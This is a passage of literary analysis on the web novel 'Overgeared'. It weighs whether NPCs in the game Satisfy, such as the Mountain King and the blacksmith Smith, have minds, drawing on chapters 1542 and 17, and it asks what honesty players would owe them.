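A passage without any player in it would be stronger evidence that NPCs have minds. Chapter 1542 opens with the Mountain King of Grenier, who has reflected every day for a thousand years on the sword marks that invaders left on his mountain. He restores and develops the marks because he wants to protect the mountain. Park does not call him an NPC there, but no human player could have been in the game for a thousand years.

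Satisfy had been open for a little over two years, or perhaps six or seven years of game time, when TV Tropes described its record. Several more years of play would still fall far short of a thousand years. Unless the makers ran the world for centuries before they let players in, most of the Mountain King's reflections are backstory, as Oliver's life may be. The narrator tells them in the same tone as everything else, so even a plain statement about an NPC's thoughts may only repeat the game's legends.

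Park describes Smith's feelings in the same plain words as Grid's, which shows how Park wants NPCs to be read. Most readers will reasonably take these descriptions at face value, and the wiki's conclusion that NPCs really are self-aware is one such reading. However, neither passage confirms that NPCs have minds.

Chapter 17 reveals more about what an NPC knows of his world. Smith never reacts to the windows or the arrows. He asks whether Grid has smelted before, and when Grid says no, he wonders aloud whether Grid is the reincarnation of Pagma, a common compliment for gifted smiths. He doesn't think of the true explanation, a bonus from a player's class. When Grid carries too much equipment and the weight limit slows him to a crawl, Smith and the knight Doran both attribute his pace to something else.

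These mistakes slightly favour the view that Smith has a mind separate from the game AI's. The software that gives Grid his bonuses has the information about his class, but Smith behaves as if he has to work things out from what he sees. However, the game AI could also be playing Smith as a character who lacks that information.

If the NPCs are persons, players also have an awkward duty to be honest with them. Grid knows he is so good at smelting because he is Pagma's successor, not a reincarnation, but he tells the blacksmith Smith only that this is his first time. Keeping a trade secret from Smith is no great wrong. But every player who talks to him also keeps from him that a company runs his world and could presumably switch it off, which is much more serious if he is a person.
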